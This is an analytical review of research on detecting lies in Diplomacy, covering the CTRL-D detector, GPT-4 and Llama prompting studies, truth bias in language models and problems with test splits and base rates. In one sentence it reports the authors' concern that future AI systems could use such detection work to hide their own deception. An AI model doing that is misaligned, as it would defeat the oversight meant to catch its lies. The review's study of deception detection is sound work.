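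CTRL-D next uses Cicero's value function to estimate the future reward each player can expect, given a position and the orders that the players might give. CTRL-D compares the estimates for the proposed orders with those for orders that the two players might give instead.

Call the player who receives the proposal i and the player who sends it j. The comparison involves four sets of orders:

- âᵢ: the orders that the sender asks the receiver to give
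- âⱼ: the orders that the sender promises to give
- aᵢ: the orders that the receiver would otherwise have given
- aⱼ: the orders that the sender might give instead of keeping the promise

If uᵢ is the value of the outcome to the receiver and uⱼ is its value to the sender, then:

- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the receiver gains by accepting the proposal if the sender is honest. Switch is what the receiver loses by accepting it if the sender breaks the promise. Edge is how much more a deceitful sender gains if the receiver accepts the proposal than if the receiver keeps to their own plan. A proposal with high values on all three looks attractive, would hurt the receiver if the promise were false, and would reward a sender who meant to cheat.

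Wongkamjan and colleagues take the receiver's own plan from Cicero's policy, the part of the agent that chooses moves. They don't explain how CTRL-D selects the sender's alternative orders, although both Switch and Edge depend on them. A sender may have several ways to betray the receiver, some much more harmful than others.

### An invented proposal with numbers

In the invented turn, Austria asks Turkey to attack Rumania from Bulgaria and promises support from Serbia. Turkey is the receiver and Austria is the sender. Turkey's own plan is to keep its army in Bulgaria, with support from Constantinople, and Austria's alternative is to attack Bulgaria from Serbia with support from Greece. Suppose that the value function gives these estimates, where a higher number is better for the player:

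| Turkey's orders | Austria's orders | Result | Value to Turkey | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Rumania | Support Turkey | Turkey takes Rumania | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Attack Rumania | Attack Bulgaria | Turkey loses Bulgaria | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Defend Bulgaria | Support Turkey | Nothing changes | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Defend Bulgaria | Attack Bulgaria | Austria's attack fails | 0.13 | 0.14 |

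The three quantities are then:

- Bait = 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06
- Switch = 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13
- Edge = 0.21 − 0.14 = 0.07

Turkey would gain a little by accepting an honest offer and lose about twice as much by accepting a dishonest one. Austria gains much more from its attack if Turkey has sent its army against Rumania. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' example, where Austria asks Italy for help in Serbia but could attack Trieste, Bait is 0.054, Switch is 0.102 and Edge is 0.011.

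The formula for Edge does not compare betrayal with keeping the promise, although Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Edge on their website as the benefit that the deceiver gains from betrayal. If honest cooperation in the invented turn were worth 0.25 to Austria instead of 0.17, Austria would do better to keep its word, but Edge would still be 0.07. A fourth quantity, uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(âᵢ, âⱼ), would measure the temptation to cheat directly. In the invented turn it would be 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04.

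The formulas also leave out Austria's intentions. Bait, Switch and Edge would be identical for an honest Austria and a lying Austria that sent the same message on the same board. They estimate whether a lie would benefit the sender, so they can only help detect lies to the extent that players lie when it benefits them. Even then, the estimates come from Cicero and may not match the player's own. A player who doesn't notice a chance to stab an ally has no reason to lie about it, and one who overrates a bad attack may lie when Cicero's estimates show no gain.

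CTRL-D combines these three numbers with the 768 that BERT uses to represent the message. A three-layer network then turns them all into a probability that the message is a lie. The network can therefore learn from the wording, the board, or both.

The network had few proposals to learn from. Only 28 of the 344 expert-annotated training messages contained any. If proposals were equally common in the other 1,500 messages, the training set had about 150 in total, and most of them were probably honest.

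### How many lies did CTRL-D catch?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the 2020 corpus, including 80 lies. It caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message, which gives a precision of 0.950, a recall of 0.238 and a lie F1 of 0.38.

The precision was calculated from only 20 flagged messages. If we treat them as independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 99.9%. The interval for recall is about 15% to 35%.

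Even the lower end of the interval for CTRL-D's precision is about three times the players' 25%. CTRL-D caught a similar share of lies to the 20% that players spotted in the 2020 test games, but the players would have wrongly flagged about 50 of the 920 honest messages if they had doubted them at their usual rate. But the players' scores come from the full set of 2,475 test messages, so they and CTRL-D were not judging the same messages.

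CTRL-D's one false alarm was over a proposal from Germany to Russia. Germany said that Austria had asked for help putting pressure on Warsaw, but that it didn't intend to give any. It suggested that Russia attack Galicia, and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden against England. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

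The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, the message didn't clearly propose any orders, so there was no logical form for the value function to assess. The parser had made mistakes on the other 20. When Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected those mistakes by hand, the detector caught five of the 20 and still missed 15. Recall rose to 0.300, or 24 of the 80 lies, and precision was 0.960.

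The paper also reports a recall of 0.413 and a precision of 0.868 on messages that explicitly propose moves, which it describes as a narrower part of the test set. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. The smallest counts that fit both are 33 lies caught out of 80, with five false alarms. But at most 39 of the original 80 lies had a logical form, so the proposals alone can't include 80 lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues may have used a different sample for this result, so it may not apply to the proposals among the original 1,000 messages.

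### Were the training and test messages separate enough?

Peskov and colleagues kept whole games out of training. Wongkamjan and colleagues chose their training messages first, then sampled the 1,000 test messages from the rest of the dataset. They don't say whether they kept games separate, so CTRL-D may have trained on parts of the conversations it was tested on.

The number of lies in the test set suggests which games its messages came from. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the whole corpus should contain about 50 lies and is very unlikely to contain 80. In the two games that Peskov and colleagues used for testing, 8.4% of messages are lies, so 1,000 messages from those games should contain about 84. Wongkamjan and colleagues may have drawn their test messages from these two games and their training messages from the others, which would largely remove the concern. But the paper doesn't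 say so, and a precision this far above any other result on the corpus should be checked on games that the network has definitely never seen.

### How much of this comes from the board?

According to the University of Maryland's project page, giving classifiers information about what the sender has to gain "dramatically improves" their ability to detect deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report the obvious test of this claim, which is to train the same network on the same messages without Bait, Switch and Edge and measure how much worse it does.

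Some detectors used the three quantities without the text. One flagged a message if Bait, Switch and Edge each exceeded a threshold, and another applied a single threshold to their weighted sum.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate thresholds | 0.140 | 0.429 |
| Weighted sum | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| CTRL-D with BERT | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with RoBERTa | 0.767 | 0.413 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues take the poor results of the two rules as evidence that CTRL-D hasn't just learned to flag any offer that looks too good to be true. This seems reasonable, but the results also mean the three quantities are not very informative on their own. The weighted sum has about the same precision and recall as the players.

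The rules may not have been tested on the same set of messages as CTRL-D. No whole number of detected lies out of 80 gives a recall of 0.429 or 0.214. Both figures are possible with 14 or 28 lies, so these preliminary experiments probably used a much smaller sample.

The last row of the table suggests that the text matters a good deal. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, left Bait, Switch and Edge unchanged. The number of lies caught rose from 19 to 33, and the number of false alarms from one to ten. This is a bigger gain in recall than the one from correcting the logical forms, although some of it may have come from flagging more messages. (CTRL-D with RoBERTa flagged 43 messages, compared with 20.)

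The board may still matter a great deal in combination with the text. "I'll support you" means one thing from a player who has nothing to gain by attacking and another from a player with two armies on the border, and a network with both kinds of information could learn the difference. The 2020 models with only text and power difference had precision far below CTRL-D's 0.95. But they also used different training messages, networks and test messages, so the gap can't be attributed to Cicero's value function alone.

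### A check on unlabelled games

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on messages from Meta's archive of WebDiplomacy games, and it flagged 1.4% of them. Since the players in those games never labelled their lies, human reviewers read the earlier messages in each conversation and compared the sender's promises with their final orders. The reviewers judged 72.7% of the flagged messages deceptive.

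In one of these messages, Austria offered to support another player's attack on Kiel in exchange for help against Bulgaria, but then didn't give the support. In another, Russia told Austria that it would bring an army from Norway and move other units back if Austria left Serbia. An error in the logical form caused CTRL-D to miss a lie in which Germany announced moves to Munich and Bohemia and called its neighbour trustworthy.

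The paper doesn't report how many flagged messages the reviewers checked. A precision of 72.7% fits 8 out of 11, 16 out of 22, or a larger multiple. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 94% with 8 out of 11, and from about 50% to 89% with 16 out of 22. The drop in precision from 95% might therefore be due to chance, or CTRL-D might be less reliable on other players' games.

The reviewers also looked for broken commitments, which are not always lies, so the precision for lies alone could be higher or lower than 72.7%.

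Another difficulty is that players break some promises in any game, so we can't judge how much CTRL-D adds without knowing how often reviewers find a broken commitment in proposals it doesn't flag. CTRL-D's 72.7% would be a modest improvement if that rate were 50%, but a very large one if it were 5%. Wongkamjan and colleagues report neither this rate nor CTRL-D's recall on these games.

### Warning a player during a game

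Wongkamjan and colleagues want to use CTRL-D to make players stop and think. In their opening example, Italy tells France that it will move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believes this and loses Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. A warning before France submitted its orders might have led it to defend Burgundy.

The work received money from a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that studies this kind of interruption. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* describes "friction" as a way to slow down a conversation with an AI system when the stakes are high, so that people examine its assumptions before acting. For example, the system might ask, "Have you explored other options?" In Diplomacy, the system would ask a player to reconsider a message from another player.

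High precision suits this purpose, because players will probably ignore warnings that are usually wrong. The average player in the 2020 games received about 200 messages. CTRL-D, which flags 1.4% of messages, would interrupt such a player about three times in a game. One of the 2020 models flagged a quarter of all messages, so it would interrupt the player about 50 times. A version of Llama that Wongkamjan and colleagues tried would interrupt even more often.

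A warning can be worth acting on even if it is right less than 95% of the time. At a precision of 72.7%, doubting a flagged message is the better choice on average if believing a lie does at least 0.4 times as much harm as doubting an honest ally. Even at 39%, the bottom of the wider interval, doubting the message would be better if believing a lie did about 1.6 times as much harm.

By contrast, a player learns very little when CTRL-D doesn't flag a message. In the main test, 61 of the 980 unflagged messages (6.2%) were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. A player who took the lack of a warning as reassurance could become more trusting than before and end up worse off.

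Players might rely too heavily on CTRL-D's judgments. An experiment on a different task, checking factual claims, gives some reason to worry about this. According to the University of Maryland's project page, people worked faster with explanations from language models, but when the model was wrong, they trusted the explanations too much and did worse than they would have without them.

The designers would also have to decide how many lies they are willing to miss. In a first draft of the paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues said they aimed to maximise recall. The published version drops that statement and emphasises precision, which fits the results better. CTRL-D produces a probability, so the designers could lower the cut-off to flag more messages, but the paper gives results for only one cut-off. We therefore don't know how many false alarms CTRL-D would raise if it were set to catch half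 of the lies.

CTRL-D calculates Bait, Switch and Edge from explicit orders, so liars who knew about the warnings could keep a proposal vague or spread it over several messages, though a vague lie might also work less well. Wongkamjan and colleagues are also concerned that future AI systems could use such work to hide their deception better.

Neither the paper nor the project page reports a trial in which people received CTRL-D's warnings while playing. Wongkamjan and colleagues list real-time games as a way to test whether the warnings would make players pause, and whether pausing would help. They also don't report how many of the 19 lies CTRL-D caught had fooled their receivers. If it mostly caught lies that players already suspected, the warnings would add little.

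*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), the nearest thing to a live trial, tested advice about how to play. Feng Gu and colleagues adapted Cicero to suggest moves and messages that fitted a player's intentions. They ran a dozen games with novices and experienced players and varied the kind of advice players received. According to the University of Maryland's summary, some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and occasionally do better than them.

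According to the summary, having advice available could help even when players didn't follow it. Warnings about lies might work the same way, by prompting players to look at the board again whether or not the flagged message was a lie. To separate this effect from the value of the detector's judgments, a trial would need to compare CTRL-D's warnings both with no warnings and with the same number of warnings attached to randomly chosen proposals.

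## Can large language models find the lies?

The detectors in the last two sections learned from a few hundred labelled lies. A large language model can take the rules, the board and a conversation as text and answer questions about them without training on Diplomacy lies. Researchers tried this on the 2020 corpus with GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, and with a small Llama model in a paper published in 2025. GPT-4 came close to the best trained classifier on part of one game, but its prompts included the orders players submitted after they had finished talking. The Llama model flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged messages were lies.

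Nobody seems to have published a test of a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 on these labels, so we don't know how well current models would do.

### Guessing, commenting and revising

Tanushree Banerjee and colleagues at Princeton University, in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, split the task into three steps:

1. GPT-3 received the rules, the board and the messages that two players exchanged in one turn. The prompt asked which messages were lies, and why.
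2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a human expert commented on GPT-3's answer, without knowing which messages were actual lies.
3. GPT-4 received all of this and decided which messages it still considered lies. The prompt allowed it to reject the comments.

The test set was the 915 messages sent to or from the winner of one game, divided into 102 conversations. Banerjee and colleagues ran the last step five times and averaged the scores. They give GPT-4's results as percentage improvements over the baselines, so the figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from those percentages.

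| Method | Lie F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.093 | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 after an expert's comments (average of three experts) | about 0.20 | about 0.57 |
| GPT-4 in a single step | about 0.22 | about 0.57 |
| GPT-4 after the most helpful expert's comments | about 0.23 | about 0.59 |
| Receivers | 0.247 | 0.556 |
| GPT-4 after GPT-3.5's comments | about 0.28 | about 0.59 |
| GPT-4 after GPT-4's comments | about 0.30 | about 0.61 |
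| Best trained LSTM from 2020 | 0.318 | 0.607 |

The paper's main result is a 39% improvement in lie F1, from about 0.22 for GPT-4 in a single step to about 0.30 after its own comments. If the scores cover all 915 messages together, GPT-4 caught about 20 lies in a single step and about 29 after its comments, while flagging only about eight more messages. The improvement therefore didn't come only from flagging more messages. But the gain is about nine lies from one game, and the published error bars only show how much the scores varied between runs on the same messages.

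It is also unclear how good these scores are, because two of the baselines contradict each other. The random-guessing scores imply that about 45 of the 915 messages were lies. With 45 lies, the receivers would have had to flag about 230 messages to get their scores, but they flagged only about 166 in the whole test set, which has more than twice as many messages. If the receivers' scores are right, at least 110 of the 915 messages were lies, and flagging every message would give a lie F1 of about 0.22, the same as GPT-4 got in a single step.

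### Were GPT-4's comments better than an expert's?

The content of the comments mattered. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced them with "No feedback.", GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3's first guess. Scores also fell sharply when they shuffled GPT-4's comments so that each one was about a different conversation. A second round of comments and revision did not improve the results further.

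The three experts were tournament players who each spent about four hours on the task and earned $100. GPT-4's comments on the same conversations cost $7.59. Lie F1 was 29% higher with GPT-4's comments than with those of the most helpful expert. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that language models give better feedback than people.

This comparison measures how much the comments helped GPT-4. It doesn't measure how well the experts could spot lies, because they commented on GPT-3's reasoning and didn't label the messages themselves. The experts mostly pointed out false alarms, while GPT-4 was better at suggesting missed lies. This may be because GPT-4 was invited to suggest lies that GPT-3 had missed, whereas the experts, according to their printed instructions, were only asked for feedback on the assessment.

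The experts' sample answers may not have helped either. One discusses the phrase "unfortunately not", which doesn't appear in the conversation above it. In another, the AI calls message 14 a lie, though the conversation has only two messages, and the suggested response is that the AI's logic is correct. These could be printing errors, but if the experts saw the same document, it gave them poor guidance.

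The experts also contradicted one another fairly often. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the three experts' comments, and it classified them as consistent in only 48 of the 102 conversations. GPT-3's first guesses tended to be worse where the experts disagreed, which suggests that some conversations were hard for both the experts and the model.

### The prompts included the orders

Receivers in the 2020 games judged messages before anyone's orders were public, but the models were given the orders, and the experts saw them too. The prompts in the Princeton paper's appendix list the territories each country held at the start of the turn, the neighbouring territories, and the orders every country submitted at the end of the turn. GPT-3 received this information for its first guess, and the models used it again when commenting and revising.

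In the invented turn from the first section, Turkey has to judge Austria's promise of support without knowing that Austria will attack Bulgaria. These prompts would show a model both the promise and the attack.

The models did use the orders in this way. In one conversation from Spring 1902, France told England that Germany had offered to send its fleet from Holland to the North Sea if France left Munich. France marked this message as a lie, and GPT-3 missed it. GPT-4's comment was that Germany had actually tried to move from Holland to Belgium, so France might be lying.

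GPT-4 was right about the message, but its reason was weak. Germany's supposed offer depended on France leaving Munich, and France was asking England how to keep Munich. Germany's move to Belgium is therefore little evidence of whether Germany made the offer.

Comparing GPT-4 with the receivers or the LSTM is unfair because only GPT-4 had access to the orders. Its advantage over the receivers (about 0.30 against 0.247) could come entirely from hindsight. But hindsight doesn't explain the 39% improvement, since GPT-4 had the orders with or without the comments. The experts also had the orders, so comparing their comments with GPT-4's is fair in this respect.

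The method couldn't warn players of lies during a game, because they see each other's orders only when it is too late to change their own. It could still help researchers look for lies in finished games, but orders mainly help with lies about moves, and a broken commitment isn't always a lie.

Even with the orders in its prompt, GPT-4 in a single step had a lower lie F1 than the receivers. The orders may have helped, but they can also mislead a model that doesn't understand the game well. One of the experts listed GPT-3's most common mistakes, which included misplacing units, misjudging which territories were next to each other, and treating a failed attempt to take a centre as a lie. GPT-3 also tended to treat a player's mention of an earlier lie to someone else as a new lie. Banerjee and colleagues report no test of the same prompts without the orders, so we can't tell how much the orders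 helped.

### Why Llama flagged almost half of the messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as a baseline for CTRL-D. Their prompts included the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender from the board alone. A player could in principle obtain these predictions during a game.

Llama was used in two ways. In direct judgement, the model received the board, the messages and the predicted orders, and output "Truthful" or "Deceptive". In alignment judgement, it classified each predicted order as consistent or inconsistent with what the sender had written. The method flagged a message if at least as many orders were inconsistent as consistent.

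| Method | Precision | Recall | Lie F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Alignment judgement | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

Direct judgement flagged 45.5% of the 1,000 test messages. Of these 455 messages, 412 were honest and 43 were lies. Flagging 455 messages at random would have caught about 36 of the 80 lies, so Llama's judgement added very little. Flagging every message would have scored a lie F1 of 0.148, almost as high as Llama's 0.161. (A recall of 0.551 fits 43 out of 78 lies, so two lies may have dropped out of the calculation.)

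Wongkamjan and colleagues describe one false alarm, in which Llama misinterpreted Cicero's prediction. France wrote that it was supporting a move from the Tyrrhenian Sea to the Western Mediterranean, and asked Austria to use Marseilles to help hold Spain. Cicero had predicted that a French army in Munich would hold. Llama treated that hold as an attack on Germany and flagged France as contradicting itself.

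Wongkamjan and colleagues found that in the other false alarms, Llama relied too heavily on Cicero's predictions. A player usually has several reasonable sets of orders to choose from, but Cicero predicts only one, so an honest player who plans something else will seem to be lying. They suggest that the baseline would improve if the model accounted for this.

The wording of the prompt may have caused more false alarms. The prompt that Wongkamjan and colleagues print gives the model a whole exchange and tells it to decide whether the other player "is being deceptive", but the corpus labels individual messages. A suspicious early message, still in the history, might have led the model to flag honest messages that came after it.

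Wongkamjan and colleagues introduced alignment judgement because direct judgement flagged so many messages, but the new method flagged too few. Its scores are consistent with about five lies among 34 flagged messages, when random flagging would have caught about three. The rule for combining orders probably contributed to the low number of flags, because a lie often concerns just one unit. A player who lies about one of six units and is open about the other five would pass the test easily.

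Results on the WebDiplomacy archive were similar. Direct judgement flagged 41.3% of messages, too many for the human reviewers to check. Alignment judgement flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers judged 28.2% of those deceptive, compared with 72.7% of the messages CTRL-D flagged. Alignment judgement did catch Germany's lie about Munich and Bohemia, which CTRL-D missed.

These results are weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3.1 8B was already a small model when Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it, and it misread the game's notation when it mistook a hold for an attack. A model that read orders correctly might do better with the same prompt, but it might still treat Cicero's predictions as the sender's real plans.

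### Do language models lean towards belief or suspicion?

Early research outside Diplomacy found that language models tend to judge messages honest, in contrast to Llama's many false alarms. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected almost 1,000 judgements from people and language models about whether messages were honest. People judged 59–64% of messages to be true, and the models judged 67–99% true, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 also didn't mention possible deception when nobody asked about it, much like the unsuspecting participants in Levine's truth-default theory.

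A later study, *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), found less truth bias in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than in other models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning models had an average truth bias of 59.3%. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* describes their truth bias as still above human benchmarks, although 59.3% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people. Some advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truths but poor at recognising lies.

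Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. They varied the length and type of communication, the share of lies and the persona that the model adopted. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model was more inclined than people to suspect lies overall, and much less accurate. Michigan State University (2025) describes the studies as having over 19,000 AI participants, but these were all personas of one model, so the number doesn't make the result more likely to hold for other models.

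The prompt can reverse the bias in the same model. Velutharambath and colleagues tested language models on arguments that writers did or didn't believe. With a simple prompt, the models, including the larger ones, called most texts truthful. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models lean towards "deceptive". Both Diplomacy studies asked for reasons or an explanation, which may have made their models more suspicious, but neither tried the same prompts without this request.

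In their explanations in that experiment, the models also often took factual accuracy or the expression of a personal opinion as a sign of honesty. That mistake would matter in Diplomacy, because a player can deceive with an accurate report about Russia's fleet or say "I think we make a great team" without meaning it.

The labels "trusting" and "suspicious" can be misleading because lies are much rarer in Diplomacy than in most experiments. In direct judgement, Llama classified 54.5% of the messages as honest, close to the 57% of statements that people believe in Bond and DePaulo's laboratory studies, where about half the statements are lies. In the Diplomacy test set, 92% of messages were honest, so a similar rate produced hundreds of false alarms. A model that classified 59.3% of messages as honest would flag about 407 out of 1,000 as lies, while the players in the 2020 test games flagged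 about 67 per 1,000.

A detector for Diplomacy therefore has to classify far more messages as truthful than people or models do in a typical experiment. Researchers could tell the model in the prompt that only about one message in 20 is a lie, or ask it for a probability and choose a cut-off on the validation game. The printed prompts in the two Diplomacy studies include neither the lie rate nor a request for a probability. The Princeton researchers instead introduce Diplomacy in their prompt as a game of "lying tactfully" and ask which messages are lies, though they add that there may be none.

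### What researchers haven't tried

Li and colleagues later used this corpus to compare how well three small language models label negotiation tactics. Qwen3-8B's labels agreed most closely with the experts'. Recognising an apology is a different task from deciding whether it is sincere, so these results don't show how well the models would detect lies.

Examples might also help models detect lies. Both studies of lie detection in Diplomacy used prompts without any labelled lies from the corpus. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, 2026) tested seven language models on seven other datasets, including courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and news. On transcripts from US trials, giving GPT-4o four labelled examples similar to the text it had to judge raised its weighted F1 from 42 to 85 out of 100. Weighted F1 averages the scores for truths and lies, giving more weight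 to the more common class.

That test contained only about a dozen transcripts. When Samaradiwakara and colleagues repeated it over ten different splits of the data, examples still raised the score a lot, from 54 to 78. But in some other cases examples made little difference or lowered the score, and smaller models trained on the task did best on most of the datasets. Step-by-step reasoning was just as unpredictable. It raised GPT-4o's score on the trials from 42 to 72 without examples, but lowered it from 85 to 63 with four. All seven datasets also had roughly equal numbers of truths and lies, so a prompt that worked well on them could still flag far too many messages in Diplomacy.

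Newer models tested on the 2020 corpus could also recall a message's label from their training data without detecting anything. The messages and labels have been public since 2020, in the same files, and several papers reprint some of the lies. The web text used to train language models may include these files. Llama and the GPT models may also have had the labels in their training data, but their low scores suggest that they didn't reliably recall them.

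Researchers could check whether a model has memorised the data by giving it the number of a game and a message, without the text, and asking for the label. If it did much better than guessing from the base rate, that would show memorisation. A failure would be less informative, because the model might recall a label when given the message's text but not when given its number. Researchers would also have to turn off web search so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

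## Can the reported scores be compared, and do they carry over to other settings?

Researchers calculated the lie F1 scores of CTRL-D (0.38), GPT-4 (about 0.30) and the players (0.225) on different sets of messages, so the order might change if all three were tested on the same messages. There is even less evidence about whether a detector trained on Diplomacy would work in other settings. In the one study that tested such a detector across many kinds of deception, it labeled every message truthful.

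### Which messages did each study use?

| Study | Test messages | Actual lies | How the researchers separated training from testing | Scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peskov and colleagues | 2,475, from two games | 207 (8.4%) | By whole game | Macro F1, lie F1 |
| *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* | 915, to or from the winner of one of those games | Unclear | No training on the corpus | Macro F1, lie F1 |
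| Wongkamjan and colleagues (CTRL-D) | 1,000 | 80 (8.0%) | By message; separation by game not reported | Precision, recall, lie F1 |
| Kuwar and colleagues (PU-Lie) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Macro F1 only |
| Velutharambath and Klinger | All 17,289, a tenth at a time | 887 (5.1%) | Ten parts; separation by game not reported | Lie F1, truth F1, accuracy |

A detector's score can depend as much on the test messages as on the model. The best 2020 model scored 11 points higher in lie F1 on the winner's messages from one test game than on both test games together. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between models in the 2020 paper.

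Wongkamjan and colleagues also compare CTRL-D with the players on different test sets, since the players' scores come from the full test games. CTRL-D's lead in precision is far too large to be explained by this mismatch. Its lead in recall, 0.238 against 0.203, means it caught about three more lies out of 80, a difference that could easily disappear on a shared test set.

The names of the scores can be misleading. Peskov and colleagues call their score a "weighted" F1, which normally means an average that gives more weight to the more common class. Always answering "truth" would score about 88 out of 100 on that measure, but they report 47.8 for it, so they must have used macro F1. Comparing their results with weighted scores from other deception research would make lies in Diplomacy look much harder to detect than they are.

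### Why whole games should stay together

In the game that Italy dominated, Italy lied privately to each of the four remaining players, saying it would accept a five-way draw. If researchers had assigned messages to the training and test sets at random, three of these lies might have ended up in the training set and the fourth in the test set. A classifier could then catch the fourth just by recognising talk of a five-way draw, which would raise its score without making it any better at finding lies in a new game.

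This problem is called leakage. Keeping all the messages from a game together would prevent it here, but keeping only each conversation together would not, because Italy told the same lie in four conversations.

Even when the data are split by game, someone who played more than once can appear in both the training and the test games. Peskov and colleagues mention repeat players but don't say how many of them are in both sets. Other researchers can't easily check, because the fields listed on the University of Maryland's data page identify the game and each sender's country but not the person.

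Leakage would usually make a detector look better than it is, so it matters most for the highest scores. The high share of lies in CTRL-D's test messages suggests that they may have come from the two 2020 test games, but PU-Lie's results don't indicate whether its test messages did.

### How much can two games tell us?

The players caught 42 of 207 lies. If the lies were independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the players' recall would be about 15% to 26%. But all of them went to only 14 seats, and some players are more trusting than others. Thirty lies sent to one player provide less information than one lie sent to each of 30 players, so the real interval is probably wider.

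Survey researchers correct for this with a design effect:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of lies, m is the average number per receiver, and ρ measures how alike one receiver's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With 14 receivers, m is about 15. If ρ were 0.1, the 207 lies would be worth about 87 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 12% and 29%. (The 0.1 is invented, but the corpus has the labels needed to estimate it.)

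Differences between whole games are harder to account for, because two test games are too few to estimate how much games vary. Suppose recall were 15% in one game and 25% in the other. The average would be 20%, with a standard error of five points. With only two games, the usual formula multiplies that error by 12.7 to get a 95% interval, which would run from 0% to over 80%.

Researchers could get more out of the same corpus by training on 11 games and testing on the twelfth, repeating this until each game has been tested once. With 12 results, the multiplier falls to 2.2. The error bars in some later papers cover only repeated runs, so they don't address this problem.

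### Converting precision to a different base rate

Lies are nearly twice as common in the 2020 test games as in the training games (8.4% against 4.5%). Precision depends on this share, but it can be converted from one base rate to another. If P is the precision at base rate b, and P′ is the precision at a new base rate b′, then

P′ ÷ (1 − P′) = [P ÷ (1 − P)] × [b′ ÷ (1 − b′)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

The left side is the number of correct flags for each false alarm. The formula assumes that the detector still catches the same share of lies and wrongly flags the same share of honest messages. The number of correct flags is then proportional to the number of lies, and the number of false alarms is proportional to the number of honest messages.

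In the test games, the players made 42 correct flags and about 124 false alarms, or 0.339 correct flags for each false alarm. There were 207 lies to 2,268 honest messages, a ratio of 0.091. At a base rate of 5%, that ratio would be 0.053:

0.339 × 0.053 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 0.20

The players' precision would then be 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or about 16%, instead of 25%. Their recall would stay the same, and their lie F1 would fall from 22.5 to about 18. The same calculation for other detectors gives:

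| Detector | Precision as tested | If 5% of messages are lies | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 25% | 16% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Context LSTM + power | 24% | 16% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Llama, direct judgement | 9% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| CTRL-D | 95% | 92% | 69% | 18% |

CTRL-D would still be useful in an ordinary Diplomacy game, but where one message in 1,000 is a lie, more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. If its true precision on the test set were 75%, the bottom of the confidence interval, its precision would be only 26% where one message in 100 is a lie.

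PU-Lie and GPT-4 are missing from the table because the conversion needs a precision and a base rate. Kuwar and colleagues report neither for PU-Lie's test set. For GPT-4, the base rate is unclear because the baselines in the Princeton paper imply two different numbers of lies.

The formula's assumption that lies are equally hard to spot in every game may also be wrong. A game with more lies may have a more skilful liar, like the player of Italy who won the prize for successful lies, and the conversion corrects only for the base rate.

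### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Velutharambath and Klinger ran the broadest test of transfer that includes Diplomacy. Their corpus, UNIDECOR, puts 164,085 texts from 14 English collections into a single format. It covers hotel reviews, opinions on abortion, courtroom testimony and several games. They trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each collection and tested each copy on all 14.

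Most of the models did best on the collection they had trained on. In the three exceptions, the difference in F1 was no more than 0.04. Transfer worked better between similar collections, such as two sets of reviews, than between different kinds of text.

The experiment doesn't show whether any clues in Diplomacy lies would carry over to other settings, because the model trained on Diplomacy learned to label everything truthful. Such a model has an F1 of zero wherever it is tested. The same happened with the models trained on Mafiascum (a forum game with secret roles) and on a large set of online reviews. Velutharambath and Klinger suggest repeating the rarer class during training to prevent this. Mafiascum would be a natural place to try it, since its vocabulary is fairly close to that of Diplomacy, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Box of Lies, a television game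 that celebrities play face to face, has a similarity of only 0.42.

The successful transfers may also be less impressive than they look. A model trained on one set of hotel reviews, OpSpam, reached an F1 of 0.76 on another set, the Boulder corpus, and a model trained on Boulder reached 0.66 on OpSpam. But half of the OpSpam reviews are deceptive, so labelling every review deceptive would score 0.67. For Boulder, the paper gives inconsistent counts. The text describes 451 of the 1,492 reviews as truthful, in which case labelling every review deceptive would score 0.82, better than the model. The table of collections lists those 451 as deceptive, in which case the same method would score only 0.46 and the transfer was a real success.

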